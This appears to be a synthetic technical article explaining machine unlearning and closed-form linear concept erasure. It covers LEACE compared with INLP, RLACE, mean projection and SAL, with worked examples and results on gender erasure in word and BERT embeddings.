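# Closed-form unlearning by removing concept directions from neural networks

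## Background on unlearning, embeddings and projections

Machine unlearning means making a trained machine-learning model lose something it learned in training while keeping everything else. The request may come from a person who invokes the "right to be forgotten" under the European Union's data protection law, from a copyright holder, or from a developer who does not want a model to help anyone build a weapon. Researchers divide the data into a forget set, which holds the examples or classes the model must forget, and a retain set, which holds those it must still know. If an image classifier knows ten classes and must lose "cat", the cat pictures are the forget set and the pictures of the other nine classes are the retain set. Forgetting alone is easy, because damaging a model enough makes it forget everything. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine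 Unlearning*, therefore also require that the model keep its accuracy on the retain set and on new data.

Many unlearning methods train the model further, adjusting its weights in many small gradient steps that each improve some score. Closed-form methods instead collect statistics from the model and use a formula to calculate the edit in one step. They usually remove a concept, meaning a property or category that a model can represent, such as a gender, a part of speech, an object class or an artist's style. They look for the directions in the model's internal vectors that represent the concept, then use a matrix to remove those directions.

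### The retrained reference

The surest way to forget data is to discard the model and train a new one on the retain set alone. Researchers use this retrained model as the standard for forgetting because the forget set did not influence it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define this standard formally in *Position*. Let D be the training data and F the forget set. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so it yields a distribution over possible models. Unlearning is exact if the edited model follows the same distribution as a model trained on D without F. It is approximate if some chosen distance between the two distributions stays below a tolerance τ. Researchers may measure that distance on the weights or on the model's behaviour.

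Retraining a model for each deletion request is rarely affordable, so researchers look for edits that approximate the result. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the largest convolutional version of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, for 18 days on 592 graphics processors, equivalent to about 29 years on a single processor.

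Kurmanji and colleagues report two objections from earlier work to using the retrained model as the reference. Training on two data sets that share no examples can produce almost identical weights, so matching the retrained weights does not prove that a model has forgotten the data. Changing the training settings also changes the retrained model, so a method may unlearn successfully without matching one particular retrained model. They add that the right amount of error on the forget set depends on the purpose. To protect privacy, the error should match the retrained model's, because an unusually high error on a record can reveal that the record was once in the data. To remove a harmful bias, they want the error to be as high as possible.

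### Embeddings and concept directions

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer represents the input as a vector of numbers, called its embedding (many papers say "features" or "activations"). A layer's main operation is to multiply the incoming embedding z by a matrix of learned weights W and add a learned offset b, called the bias. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) writes this as Wz + b. A simple nonlinear function usually follows. In a classifier, the last such layer, called the head, turns the final embedding into one score per class.

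Removing a concept with a matrix only makes sense if the concept has a simple shape among the embeddings. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) starts with the classic example, in which some language models' embedding of "king" minus that of "queen" roughly equals the embedding of "man" minus that of "woman". This shared difference is a concept direction for gender. Adding it to a word's embedding or subtracting it switches the gender and leaves most of the rest unchanged.

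To test whether a layer holds a concept in this form, researchers train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the concept from the layer's frozen embeddings. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name and compared probes to thermometers, because a probe measures a layer without changing the model. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 residual blocks, their probes for the object class were wrong on 94% of validation images after the first block and on 31% after the last. The error falls because the later layers arrange the information in the image so that a linear classifier can use it.

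Not every concept has a direction, and the ones that do may not be the ones a researcher first thinks of. The survey describes a small language model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for black versus white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy on its embeddings, while probes for the current player's versus the opponent's stones reached 99%. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which spans two dimensions, so deleting one direction cannot remove it. GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, solved 75% of analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" in one test and under 30% in a larger one. The survey concludes that a claim about a concept direction is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, definition of the concept and data set. The same limits apply to an eraser, because it is computed from one layer's embeddings and one set of labels.

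### Removing one direction by hand

Take an embedding with just two numbers, x = (3, 2), and suppose that the concept lies along q = (1, 0). The dot product of q and x measures how far x extends along q:

1 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 3.

The part of x that lies along q is therefore 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves (3, 2) − (3, 0) = (0, 2). The first coordinate, which carried the concept, is now zero, and the same procedure makes it zero for every other embedding.

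A single matrix does all of this at once. Write qᵀ ("q-transpose") for q laid out as a row. The product qqᵀ is then the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and I is the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which changes nothing. Their difference is

P = I − qqᵀ, with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1),

and P times (3, 2) is (0, 2), as before. The formula works for any q of length 1, in any number of dimensions. To remove several directions, choose them at right angles to one another, each of length 1, set them side by side as the columns of a matrix Q, and use I − QQᵀ.

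Applying P again leaves (0, 2) unchanged. A linear map that leaves all of its outputs unchanged in this way is a projection. P is an orthogonal projection because it moves each point perpendicularly onto the line that remains. An oblique projection moves points at a different angle. For example, the matrix with rows (0, ½) and (0, 1) also sends (1, 0) to zero, but it takes (3, 2) to (1, 2). Its outputs all lie on the line where the first coordinate is half the second, so the first coordinate adds no information. This projection moves the point by 2 units, while the orthogonal projection moves it by 3. If most of the data lean toward that line, the oblique projection disturbs them less, and the eraser in *LEACE* (2023) uses this freedom.

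An engineer can apply P to the embedding each time the model runs, or build it into the next layer once. Because W(Pz) + b = (WP)z + b, replacing the weight matrix W with WP has the same effect and adds no computation when the model runs. Hatami and colleagues edit weights this way, with an extra factor that sets how strongly to edit each layer.

### Rank, null space and singular values

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its outputs can take. The identity matrix in two dimensions has rank 2, while P has rank 1 because all its outputs lie on the vertical axis. The rank of an edit is instead the number of independent directions that it removes or changes. P removes one direction, so it is a rank-one edit. In a layer 512 numbers wide, a rank-one edit of this kind leaves 511 directions untouched, and the harm it does depends on what else the model had stored along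 the removed direction.

The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that it sends to zero. For P, these are the multiples of (1, 0), the concept direction. A linear classifier that detects the concept has a different null space. If it scores each embedding by its dot product with the weights w = (1, 0), its null space is the vertical axis, where every score is zero. P projects the data onto this same axis. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) built a method on this observation in *Null It Out*. They train a linear classifier for a property such as gender, project the embeddings onto the classifier's null space, train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no classifier succeeds. For a property with two values, each round lowers the rank of the embeddings by at most one.

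Earlier work on gender chose directions by hand, such as the embedding of "he" minus that of "she". The singular value decomposition finds directions from the data alone. It writes any matrix as a product UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 and the diagonal entries of Σ, largest first, measure how strongly the data extend along each direction. Suppose the columns of a matrix are the embeddings of three images, (3, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 1). The decomposition gives the direction (1, 0) with singular value 5, since 3² + 4² = 5², and the direction (0, 1) with singular value 1. The first direction accounts for 25/26 of the total squared length. If the three images were the forget set, a rank-one edit designed to delete most of their embeddings would remove (1, 0). The calculation includes no retained images, so it cannot show whether (1, 0) also matters for the retain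 set.

### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce embeddings with the same number of dimensions. Radford and colleagues trained them together on 400 million captioned images to make each image's embedding similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. Similarity is measured by the cosine, which is the dot product of the two embeddings after scaling each to length 1.

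CLIP can classify images without any further training. For each class, the user writes a short caption such as "A photo of a dog." and passes it through the text encoder. CLIP compares the image's embedding with each caption's embedding, and the softmax function converts the similarities into probabilities. The predicted class is the one whose caption is most similar to the image. Suppose the image's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), the dog caption's is (1, 0) and the cat caption's is (0, 1). The similarities are 0.8 for dog and 0.6 for cat, so the prediction is "dog". On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

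*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) expresses the same procedure as a matrix whose columns are the caption embeddings, one per class. CLIP's classification head is therefore an ordinary linear layer whose weights come from text. In the toy example, projecting out the dog caption's embedding changes the image's embedding to (0, 0.6). Its similarity to "dog" falls to zero, and the predicted class becomes "cat". Computing this edit requires no pictures of dogs.

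### Removing records and removing concepts

People use "unlearning" for two different goals, which *Revisiting the Past* (2025) defines informally. In data-level unlearning, the user wants a model that behaves as if it had never trained on certain records. In concept-level unlearning, the user wants a model that produces nothing related to a topic, such as Harry Potter, regardless of where it learned about it. *Revisiting the Past* classifies LEACE as a concept-level method.

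In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) illustrate how much removing training examples can differ from removing a concept. Their example is a data set of various shapes, with a forget set of two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three still classifies the two circles correctly, because it has plenty of other circles to learn from. It gets the star wrong, because stars are rare. Removing the concept would mean matching a model that had never trained on any circle or star. They propose calling the removal of examples "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of concepts. Yoon and colleagues propose reserving "machine unlearning" for the deletion of records and using other terms for everything else. Because the terms are unsettled, the model a paper uses for comparison is a safer guide to its aim.

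When the forget set contains every example of the concept, as when the task is to drop a whole class, the two definitions call for the same retrained model. Yet the concept can still be partly recovered from that model's embeddings. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *ESC*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They retrained a convolutional network without one class and then fitted a new linear probe to its frozen embeddings. The network itself never predicted the missing class, but the probe recognised 41.3% of that class's training images, compared with 98.4% using the original network's embeddings and about 10% for random guessing. Presumably some of the shapes and textures learned from the other nine classes helped the probe recognise the tenth. Because the probe was trained on labelled images of the missing class, its score measures how easily someone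 could teach the class back, not what the network could do unaided. The 41.3% is acceptable if the goal was to delete records, but not if it was to remove the concept.

Concept erasure thus limits what the embeddings may contain more strictly than retraining does. But as Triantafillou and colleagues point out, a method that works on embeddings may guarantee erasure only against a chosen family of predictors, such as linear classifiers, and it does not have to reproduce the weights of any retrained model.

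Both requests differ from output suppression, in which a model no longer outputs a concept that its embeddings still encode. Hatami and colleagues describe a way to do this with very little computation. Lowering the bias for "cat" in the last layer far enough stops the classifier from predicting "cat" without changing any embedding. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that treating removal and suppression as interchangeable leads to confusion about what unlearning can do for legal compliance.

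### SCRUB and concept scrubbing

SCRUB and concept scrubbing are different methods, despite their similar names. SCRUB ("SCalable Remembering and Unlearning unBound"), by Kurmanji and colleagues, trains a copy of the model, the student, to match the outputs of the original, the teacher, on the retain set and to diverge from them on the forget set. It uses gradient training throughout, so it is a natural comparison for closed-form methods. Concept scrubbing, from *LEACE*, applies that paper's closed-form eraser to a network's layers one after another, without gradient training.

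## What it means for a concept to be linearly undetectable

A closed-form eraser needs an exact target. *LEACE* uses linear guardedness, a condition on the embeddings that covers every linear predictor. "The concept is gone" is too vague to calculate with, and whether a linear probe fails depends on which probe was trained.

### The definition

X is the embedding of a randomly drawn example, and Z is its class, such as cat or dog. A linear predictor computes one score per class, WX + b. A loss function L turns the scores and the true class into a penalty of zero or more. The definition covers every loss that is convex in the scores, meaning that the loss at the average of two sets of scores is never higher than the average of their losses. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of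 the true class.

Training a linear predictor means searching for the W and b with the lowest average loss. X linearly guards Z if, for every convex loss, that lowest average is as high as any vectors could make it. In symbols, with E for the average over examples and X′ for any random vectors (with a finite mean) that could accompany the same labels, X attains

max over X′ of min over W and b of E[L(WX′ + b, Z)].

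The embeddings are then among the worst possible for predicting the concept linearly.

If every embedding is zero, a linear predictor has to give the same scores b to every example. *LEACE* calls the lowest loss of such a constant predictor the trivially attainable loss. No embeddings can force a higher loss, because a predictor can always set W to zero and ignore them. Linear guardedness therefore means that no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess. For cross-entropy, that guess gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the data. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, it assigns 50% to each and has a loss of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. With 90% cats, its loss is 0.325 and its accuracy is 90%, so a probe that is right 90% of the time on such data may not have detected the concept.

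The idea comes from Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. Their version uses only cross-entropy and lets the best linear classifier improve on the constant guess by up to a tolerance ε. The definition in *LEACE* has no tolerance and applies to all convex losses.

### Four equivalent conditions

Nobody could check the definition directly, since it ranges over infinitely many losses and predictors. *LEACE* proves that each of these conditions is equivalent to it:

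- For every convex loss, no linear predictor beats the best constant guess.
- Every class has the same mean embedding.
- Every coordinate of the embedding has zero covariance with every class label.
- Every linear predictor shows statistical parity, meaning that its average scores are the same in every class.

Checking the second condition requires computing only a few averages, and the third and fourth conditions follow from it. Suppose class i makes up a fraction pᵢ of the data and has mean embedding μᵢ, the mean of all the data is μ, and a label equals 1 for members of class i and 0 for everything else. The covariance of this label with the embedding is pᵢ(μᵢ − μ), which is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean. A linear predictor's average score over class i is Wμᵢ + b, so equal class means give equal average scores. Conversely, a predictor that outputs the embedding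 itself gives every class the same average score only if the class means are equal.

### Why equal means leave nothing to use

The link between equal means and failed prediction rests on Jensen's inequality, which extends the definition of convexity from two points to any number. Within class i, the average loss is at least the loss at the average score. Because the predictor is linear, the average score is the score of the average embedding. Hence

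average loss over class i ≥ L(Wμᵢ + b, i).

A linear predictor's loss on the real embeddings is never lower than it would be if each embedding were replaced by its class mean. If all the classes share one mean μ, this replacement gives every example the same scores, Wμ + b. The prediction is then constant, so its loss cannot be lower than the trivially attainable loss.

The converse can be proved using cross-entropy alone. At the best constant guess, with W at zero, the slope of the average loss with respect to row i of W is pᵢ(μ − μᵢ). If some class mean differs from the overall mean, this slope is not zero for that class, and a small step against it lowers the loss. The constant guess can therefore be optimal for cross-entropy only if all the class means are equal. Equal means also make a constant guess optimal for every other convex loss, so if logistic regression (a linear classifier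 trained on cross-entropy) can't do better than a constant guess, neither can a linear classifier trained on squared error or any other convex loss.

A blog post by EleutherAI, where the first author of *LEACE* works, explains the geometry for two classes. Let δ be the mean embedding of one class minus that of the other. For the usual classification losses, every linear predictor that beats the constant guess has weights whose dot product with δ is positive. If an edit makes the two means equal, δ becomes zero, so no linear predictor can beat the constant guess.

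### Which edits guard a concept

An affine edit replaces each embedding x with Px + b. The cross-covariance matrix C contains the covariances between the original embedding coordinates and the labels, with one row per coordinate and one column per class. Multiplying each embedding by P changes C to PC, and adding b does not change the covariances, so the edited embeddings have cross-covariance PC. By the zero-covariance condition, the edit guards the concept if and only if PC = 0, which means that the null space of P contains every column of C.

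Another post by EleutherAI shows that column i equals pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) times the difference between the mean embedding inside class i and the mean embedding outside it. The condition requires only that P send these differences to zero.

Take two cats with embeddings (5, 2) and (3, 2), and two dogs with embeddings (3, 0) and (1, 2). Adding the two coordinates gives 7 and 5 for the cats and 3 and 3 for the dogs, so a linear classifier separates them perfectly. The class means are (4, 2) and (2, 1), and their difference is δ = (2, 1). The columns of C are ¼δ for cats and −¼δ for dogs, so P only has to send one direction to zero. The matrix

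P, with rows (1, −2) and (0, 0),

does so, because 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. It moves the cats to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the dogs to (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Both means are now (0, 0).

Two plausible alternatives fail on the same four points. If we delete the first coordinate, where the means differ most, the second still averages 2 for cats and 1 for dogs. If we project out the weights of the successful classifier, (1, 1), the means still differ by (½, −½). The method in *Null It Out* needs repeated rounds because the direction a classifier uses may not be the direction in which the means differ.

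Many matrices satisfy PC = 0, including the zero matrix, which deletes everything. The eraser in *LEACE* is the one that changes the embeddings least.

### Same mean, different spread

The edited cats and dogs lie on a line, the cats at −1 and 1 and the dogs at −3 and 3. Both groups have mean 0, but their variances are 1 and 9. Any linear score wx + b has the same average, b, over each group, so logistic regression sets w = 0 and gives every animal a 50% chance of being a cat. A quadratic classifier can separate the groups, because x² − 5 is −4 for both cats and 4 for both dogs.

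*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to polynomial predictors. To defeat every quadratic predictor, the classes must have equal covariance matrices as well as equal means. To defeat polynomials of degree N, they must agree on the average of every product of up to N coordinates. To defeat every possible predictor, they must have identical distributions. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can achieve this while keeping the rest of the embedding useful, unless we know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the embedding could hold the concept in encrypted form, and removing it is probably at least as hard as decoding it. Linear guardedness is attractive because a formula can achieve it exactly.

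Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee covers convex losses and average scores but not accuracy, which is not a convex loss. A person who calls everything above 2 a dog and everything else a cat gets three of the four edited animals right, while the constant guess gets two. Outliers can make this gap much larger. If 99 cats are at 1 and one is at −99, and 99 dogs are at −1 and one is at 99, both means are zero, so the embeddings guard the concept. Yet the rule "positive means cat" is right for 198 of the 200 animals. A probe trained to its optimum on cross-entropy would still return a constant here, because the two outliers would add too much to its loss if it used that rule. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about ranking, which is that a linear score can still tend to place one class above the other when their means are equal.

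This also limits what a failed probe can show. A probe trained on the same examples that supplied the means for the eraser fails by construction, as He and colleagues point out. On new examples the class means will differ slightly, so guardedness holds only approximately. The difference shrinks as the number of examples used to compute the eraser grows relative to the embedding's width. But a probe can have a loss close to that of a constant guess and still be accurate. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a classifier that always gives the correct class slightly more than half the probability. If it gives 51%, its cross-entropy is 0.673, only 0.02 below the constant guess, and its accuracy is 100%. A test on new examples should therefore report accuracy as well as loss.

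### Detectable within a subgroup

Means that are equal over a whole data set can be unequal within parts of it. He et al. studied 19,237 chest radiographs from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

Suppose the mean embedding depended only on the diagnosis, with value a for a collapsed lung and c otherwise. Images with a tube would then average 0.88a + 0.12c, and those without would average 0.11a + 0.89c. The difference, 0.77(a − c), is zero only if a = c. In that case, no linear classifier could use the embeddings to predict the diagnosis. An eraser that gives images with and without a tube the same overall mean, but keeps some linear information about the diagnosis, must therefore leave the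 tube linearly detectable within at least one of the two diagnosis groups. The tube did remain detectable within diagnosis groups after erasure with LEACE.

The problem also occurs outside medical imaging. *Bias in Bios* is a collection of short biographies labelled by gender and profession. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), separate linear probes for each profession still found much of the gender information after most erasure methods, even though the embeddings passed the overall linear test. Someone who knows a person's profession can thus learn more about their gender from the embedding than the overall test suggests.

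### Undetectable and unused

A model may still be able to use a concept that no linear classifier can detect. *LEACE* rules this out only if the family of classifiers is expressive enough relative to the model, and linear classifiers are not expressive enough relative to a deep network. Many networks use units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two such units, one fed x and the other fed −x, add up to the absolute value of x. For the edited animals, that sum is 1 for each cat and 3 for each dog, so one layer after the edit the means differ again and a linear classifier works perfectly. Whether a given network has weights that do this is an empirical question, but guardedness at the edited layer does not rule it out.

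A single linear layer can be enough to recover a linearly undetectable concept if the model then picks the class with the highest score. Ravfogel and colleagues show this with four clusters, one in each quadrant of the plane. Suppose the concept is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so both groups have mean (0, 0). A four-class classifier with one weight vector pointing into each quadrant can identify a point's quadrant, which determines whether the concept is present. They also tested embeddings of biographies from BERT, a language model, after an eraser had removed gender. Classifiers with four to eight output classes, trained to leak gender through their choice of class, recovered it almost completely. This shows what a later layer could do, rather than what an ordinary profession classifier does. For classifiers with only two outputs, they also prove a limit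 on the leak under some simplifying assumptions.

Conversely, a layer can hold a concept in linear form that the model does not use there. If the next layer's weights send δ, the difference between the means, to zero, that difference has no effect downstream, however well a probe can read it. *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how much worse the model became at filling in missing words. The damage was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, although linear probes read parts of speech best from earlier layers. BERT may make little use of the information in those earlier layers, or its later layers may rebuild it from what the edit left behind. Editing one layer at a time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

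## LEACE and the smallest edit that removes a concept

Among all the affine edits that guard a concept, meaning those with PC = 0, *LEACE* chooses the P and b that minimise

E‖Px + b − x‖²,

the average squared distance between an embedding and its edited version. An embedding also carries everything else the model has computed about the input, and a small edit should leave most of that usable. Distance is only a proxy for this, because the objective contains no information about which other concepts matter. Several refinements from 2025 and 2026 try to supply that information.

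### The formula, step by step

The solution needs three statistics, all of which can come from one pass over labelled examples: the mean embedding μ, the cross-covariance matrix C, and the covariance matrix S, which contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates. Let R be the symmetric matrix whose square is S. The edit is then

LEACE(x) = x − R QQᵀ R⁻¹ (x − μ).

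Reading the product from right to left gives the steps:

1. Subtract the mean μ from the embedding.
2. Multiply by R⁻¹. This is called whitening, and it gives the data a variance of 1 in every direction, with no correlation between coordinates.
3. Keep only the part that lies along the concept. The columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the columns of R⁻¹C, the whitened cross-covariance, so QQᵀ projects onto exactly those directions.
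4. Multiply by R to undo the whitening.
5. Subtract the result from the original embedding.

If the data do not vary in some direction, S has no inverse, so *LEACE* uses the pseudoinverse, which leaves that direction unchanged. For a concept with k classes, the edit removes at most k − 1 directions. Fitting the edit requires labels, but applying it to a new embedding does not.

### A worked example

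Take 16 animals, four at each of the points (2, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−2, −1). At (2, 1) and (0, −1), three of the four are cats and one is a dog. At the other two points, one is a cat and three are dogs. The overall mean is (0, 0), the cats' mean is (0.5, 0) and the dogs' mean is (−0.5, 0). The covariance matrix is

S, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1).

The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so the edit must send (1, 0) to zero. The square root R has rows (3, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5, and its inverse has rows (2, −1)/√5 and (−1, 3)/√5. Whitening the direction (1, 0) gives q = (2, −1)/√5, which already has length 1 and is the only column of Q.

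Whitening moves an animal at (2, 1) to (3, 1)/√5. The dot product of this vector with q is (3 × 2 − 1 × 1)/5 = 1, so its part along the concept is q. Undoing the whitening turns q into (1, 0), and subtracting that from (2, 1) leaves (1, 1). The same steps move (0, 1) to (1, 1) and the other two points to (−1, −1). In general, LEACE sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). Every animal moves by 1 unit, so the mean squared change is 1. Each of the two remaining points holds four cats and four dogs.

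The orthogonal projection instead sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂). It leaves half the animals where they are and moves the other half by 2 units. This guards the concept equally well, but the mean squared change is 2, which is twice as large.

In two dimensions it's easy to check that no linear edit does better. Any matrix that sends (1, 0) to zero turns (x₁, x₂) into (cx₂, dx₂) for some numbers c and d. Using the variances and covariance in S, the mean squared change is

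(2 − 2c + c²) + (1 − d)².

The first bracket has its minimum value of 1 at c = 1, and the second is zero at d = 1. The orthogonal projection uses c = 0, which makes the first bracket 2.

The value c = 1 is also the slope of the regression line that predicts x₁ from x₂. LEACE has to discard x₁, but x₂ still contains some information about it, so LEACE replaces x₁ with its best linear prediction from x₂. This doesn't reintroduce the concept, because x₂ has the same mean for cats and dogs. In higher dimensions, LEACE likewise replaces each coordinate with its best linear prediction from the parts of the embedding that are uncorrelated with the concept. A later layer that uses x₁ then receives an estimate of it, whereas orthogonal projection would supply a constant.

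If the lost and kept coordinates are uncorrelated, the kept ones can't help restore the lost ones, so the two projections are the same. *MidSteer* (2026) proves a case of this for activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding or deleting a direction in its embeddings. It shows that simply deleting the direction is the LEACE edit if the data have mean zero and are already white. Real embeddings usually have strongly correlated coordinates, so simple deletion moves them further than necessary.

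### Why one map is best for every norm

An engineer might object that ordinary distance treats all directions alike, while the model may be far more sensitive to some than to others. One could weight the squared error accordingly. In the example, weights α and β on the two coordinates change the objective to

α(2 − 2c + c²) + β(1 − d)².

The best choice is still c = d = 1, because c appears only in the first term and d only in the second.

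The general proof in *LEACE* works the same way. Each output coordinate depends on its own row of P, and the constraint PC = 0 applies to each row separately, so the problem splits into a separate problem for each coordinate. Weighting a coordinate multiplies its objective by a constant, which doesn't change the solution. Any norm that comes from an inner product is a weighted sum of squares along some set of perpendicular axes, so the argument covers all such norms if those axes are used as the coordinates. The eraser can therefore be computed without knowing the model's sensitivities. The result does not extend to a measure of harm whose weights vary from one input to the next, as they may in a deep network.

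One practical drawback of LEACE's oblique projection is that it can lengthen vectors, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the example, LEACE turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). When LEACE was applied throughout a network, the embeddings at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed. LEACE cannot raise the total variance on the data used for the fit, so numerical error or unusual inputs presumably caused the growth. Averaging the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal one solved the problem. Both matrices satisfy PC = 0, so any weighted average of them does too and still removes the concept.

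### Four earlier methods

For a concept with two classes, the LEACE formula simplifies. Let δ be the difference between the class means and let w = S⁻¹δ, which points along the weights that least-squares regression would use to predict the class. Then

LEACE(x) = x − δ × (w · (x − μ)) / (w · δ).

The classifier weights w determine how far each embedding moves, and δ determines the direction. Earlier methods used a single direction for both.

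Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out*, uses w for both. In the example, w = (1, −1), and projecting it out replaces both of each animal's coordinates with their average, (x₁ + x₂)/2. The cats' mean is then (0.25, 0.25) and the dogs' is (−0.25, −0.25), so INLP needs a second round, which deletes everything that is left. Ravfogel and colleagues chose orthogonal projections because they move each point to the nearest point of the remaining subspace. That is correct for a fixed subspace, but PC = 0 only restricts what the matrix sends to zero. LEACE also optimises the subspace on which the outputs lie.

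In their main test, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe word embeddings to remove gender. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, which is expected because INLP is a linear method.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) explains why INLP needs so many rounds. INLP usually trains a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose weights depend on the points nearest the boundary between the classes and ignore the points deep inside each class. Projecting out the direction of those weights can leave most of the data nearly as separable as before. The paper proposes mean projection, which projects out δ, the difference between the class means, and finishes in one step. INLP needed 10 to 15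 rounds in the same experiments. After either method, a linear classifier sorted words into masculine, feminine and neutral with 34% to 35% accuracy, about the level of guessing.

INLP did score better on some other tests, including agreement with human judgements of word similarity. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues obtained the same improvements by following mean projection with random projections, so the gains did not come from removing gender. They also describe a version that replaces each mean with a multidimensional median, which a few outliers cannot pull away from most of the data. Computing that median takes too much computation in high dimensions, so they recommend the mean.

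*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) extends the idea to concepts with many values. Its method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), computes the singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance matrix and projects out the directions with the largest singular values. Removing every direction with a nonzero singular value guards the concept exactly and, for two classes, is identical to mean projection. In the paper's test on GloVe, removing one direction did not reduce a linear classifier's accuracy, but removing two reduced it to 50.2%. A two-class concept should need only one, so the first direction presumably reflected the overall mean of the embeddings, which centring would have removed.

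*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) treats erasure as a game between two players. One chooses an orthogonal projection that removes k directions to maximize a linear classifier's loss, and the other trains the classifier to minimize it. For squared error, the paper gives a formula for the solution, which removes the covariance between embedding and label. It has no formula for logistic regression, so its method, RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), alternates gradient steps for the two players. By the guardedness theorem, removing δ already raises the loss of every linear classifier to that of a constant guess, and no projection can raise it further. For two classes, mean projection therefore reaches the optimum in one step, while RLACE approaches it by training.

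These methods give the following results on the 16 animals, if INLP uses a least-squares classifier and RLACE reaches its optimum.

| Method | How it finds the directions | Type of projection | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Trains a classifier in each round | Orthogonal | (0, 0), after two rounds | 3 |
| RLACE | Trains a projection against a classifier | Orthogonal | (0, x₂) | 2 |
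| Mean projection | Subtracts one class mean from the other | Orthogonal | (0, x₂) | 2 |
| SAL | Decomposes the cross-covariance matrix | Orthogonal | (0, x₂) | 2 |
| LEACE | Whitens, then projects out the cross-covariance | Oblique | (x₂, x₂) | 1 |

Another method ignores the labels and deletes the principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) compares this with LEACE on document embeddings, where the unwanted concept is a document's source or language. Deleting principal components helped less consistently than LEACE and strongly degraded the embeddings on a general benchmark. LEACE helped most when the concept lay along a dominant direction. Deleting principal components is also most likely to remove the concept in that case, but it removes whatever else lies along the deleted directions without adjusting for it.

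### The test on biographies

*LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form* tests the method on the biographies in *Bias in Bios*. It erases gender from the last-layer BERT embedding of each biography, then trains new logistic regression classifiers to recover it. LEACE reduced the classifiers' accuracy to chance with a small edit that removed one direction. RLACE brought accuracy close to chance, but INLP did not. LEACE ran about 100 times faster than RLACE.

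Ravfogel and colleagues had run a similar comparison of RLACE and INLP. A classifier predicted gender from the original embeddings with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. Removing one direction with RLACE lowered gender accuracy to 52.5% and barely changed profession accuracy, which went from 79.1% to 78.9%. Removing one direction with INLP left gender accuracy at 99.0%. Removing 100 directions with INLP lowered it to 53.2%, but also lowered profession accuracy to 71.9%.

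Guarding the concept is useful here only if it makes the profession classifier fairer. *LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form* measures this with the gap in true positive rates. For each profession, the gap is the percentage of women whom the classifier labels correctly minus the same percentage for men. The overall score is the root mean square of these gaps across professions.

| | Profession accuracy | Gender gap in true positive rates |
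|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with the classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

With the existing classifier, LEACE cut the gap by more than half and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The gap also became less closely tied to stereotype, as its correlation with the proportion of women in each profession fell from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting the classifier to the edited embeddings recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but undid most of the improvement, leaving the gap only a fifth below its original value.

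Guardedness does not rule this out, because it equalises average scores over all men and all women, whereas the gap is between men and women in the same profession. A refitted classifier can give female surgeons lower "surgeon" scores than male surgeons, as long as differences elsewhere balance the averages. Similarly, in the RLACE experiment, the gap with a refitted classifier fell by only a quarter, from 0.145 to 0.109, although gender had become linearly undetectable. Someone who erases a concept to make decisions fairer therefore has to measure the decisions themselves, and do so again after any retraining.

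### Protecting a task's covariance

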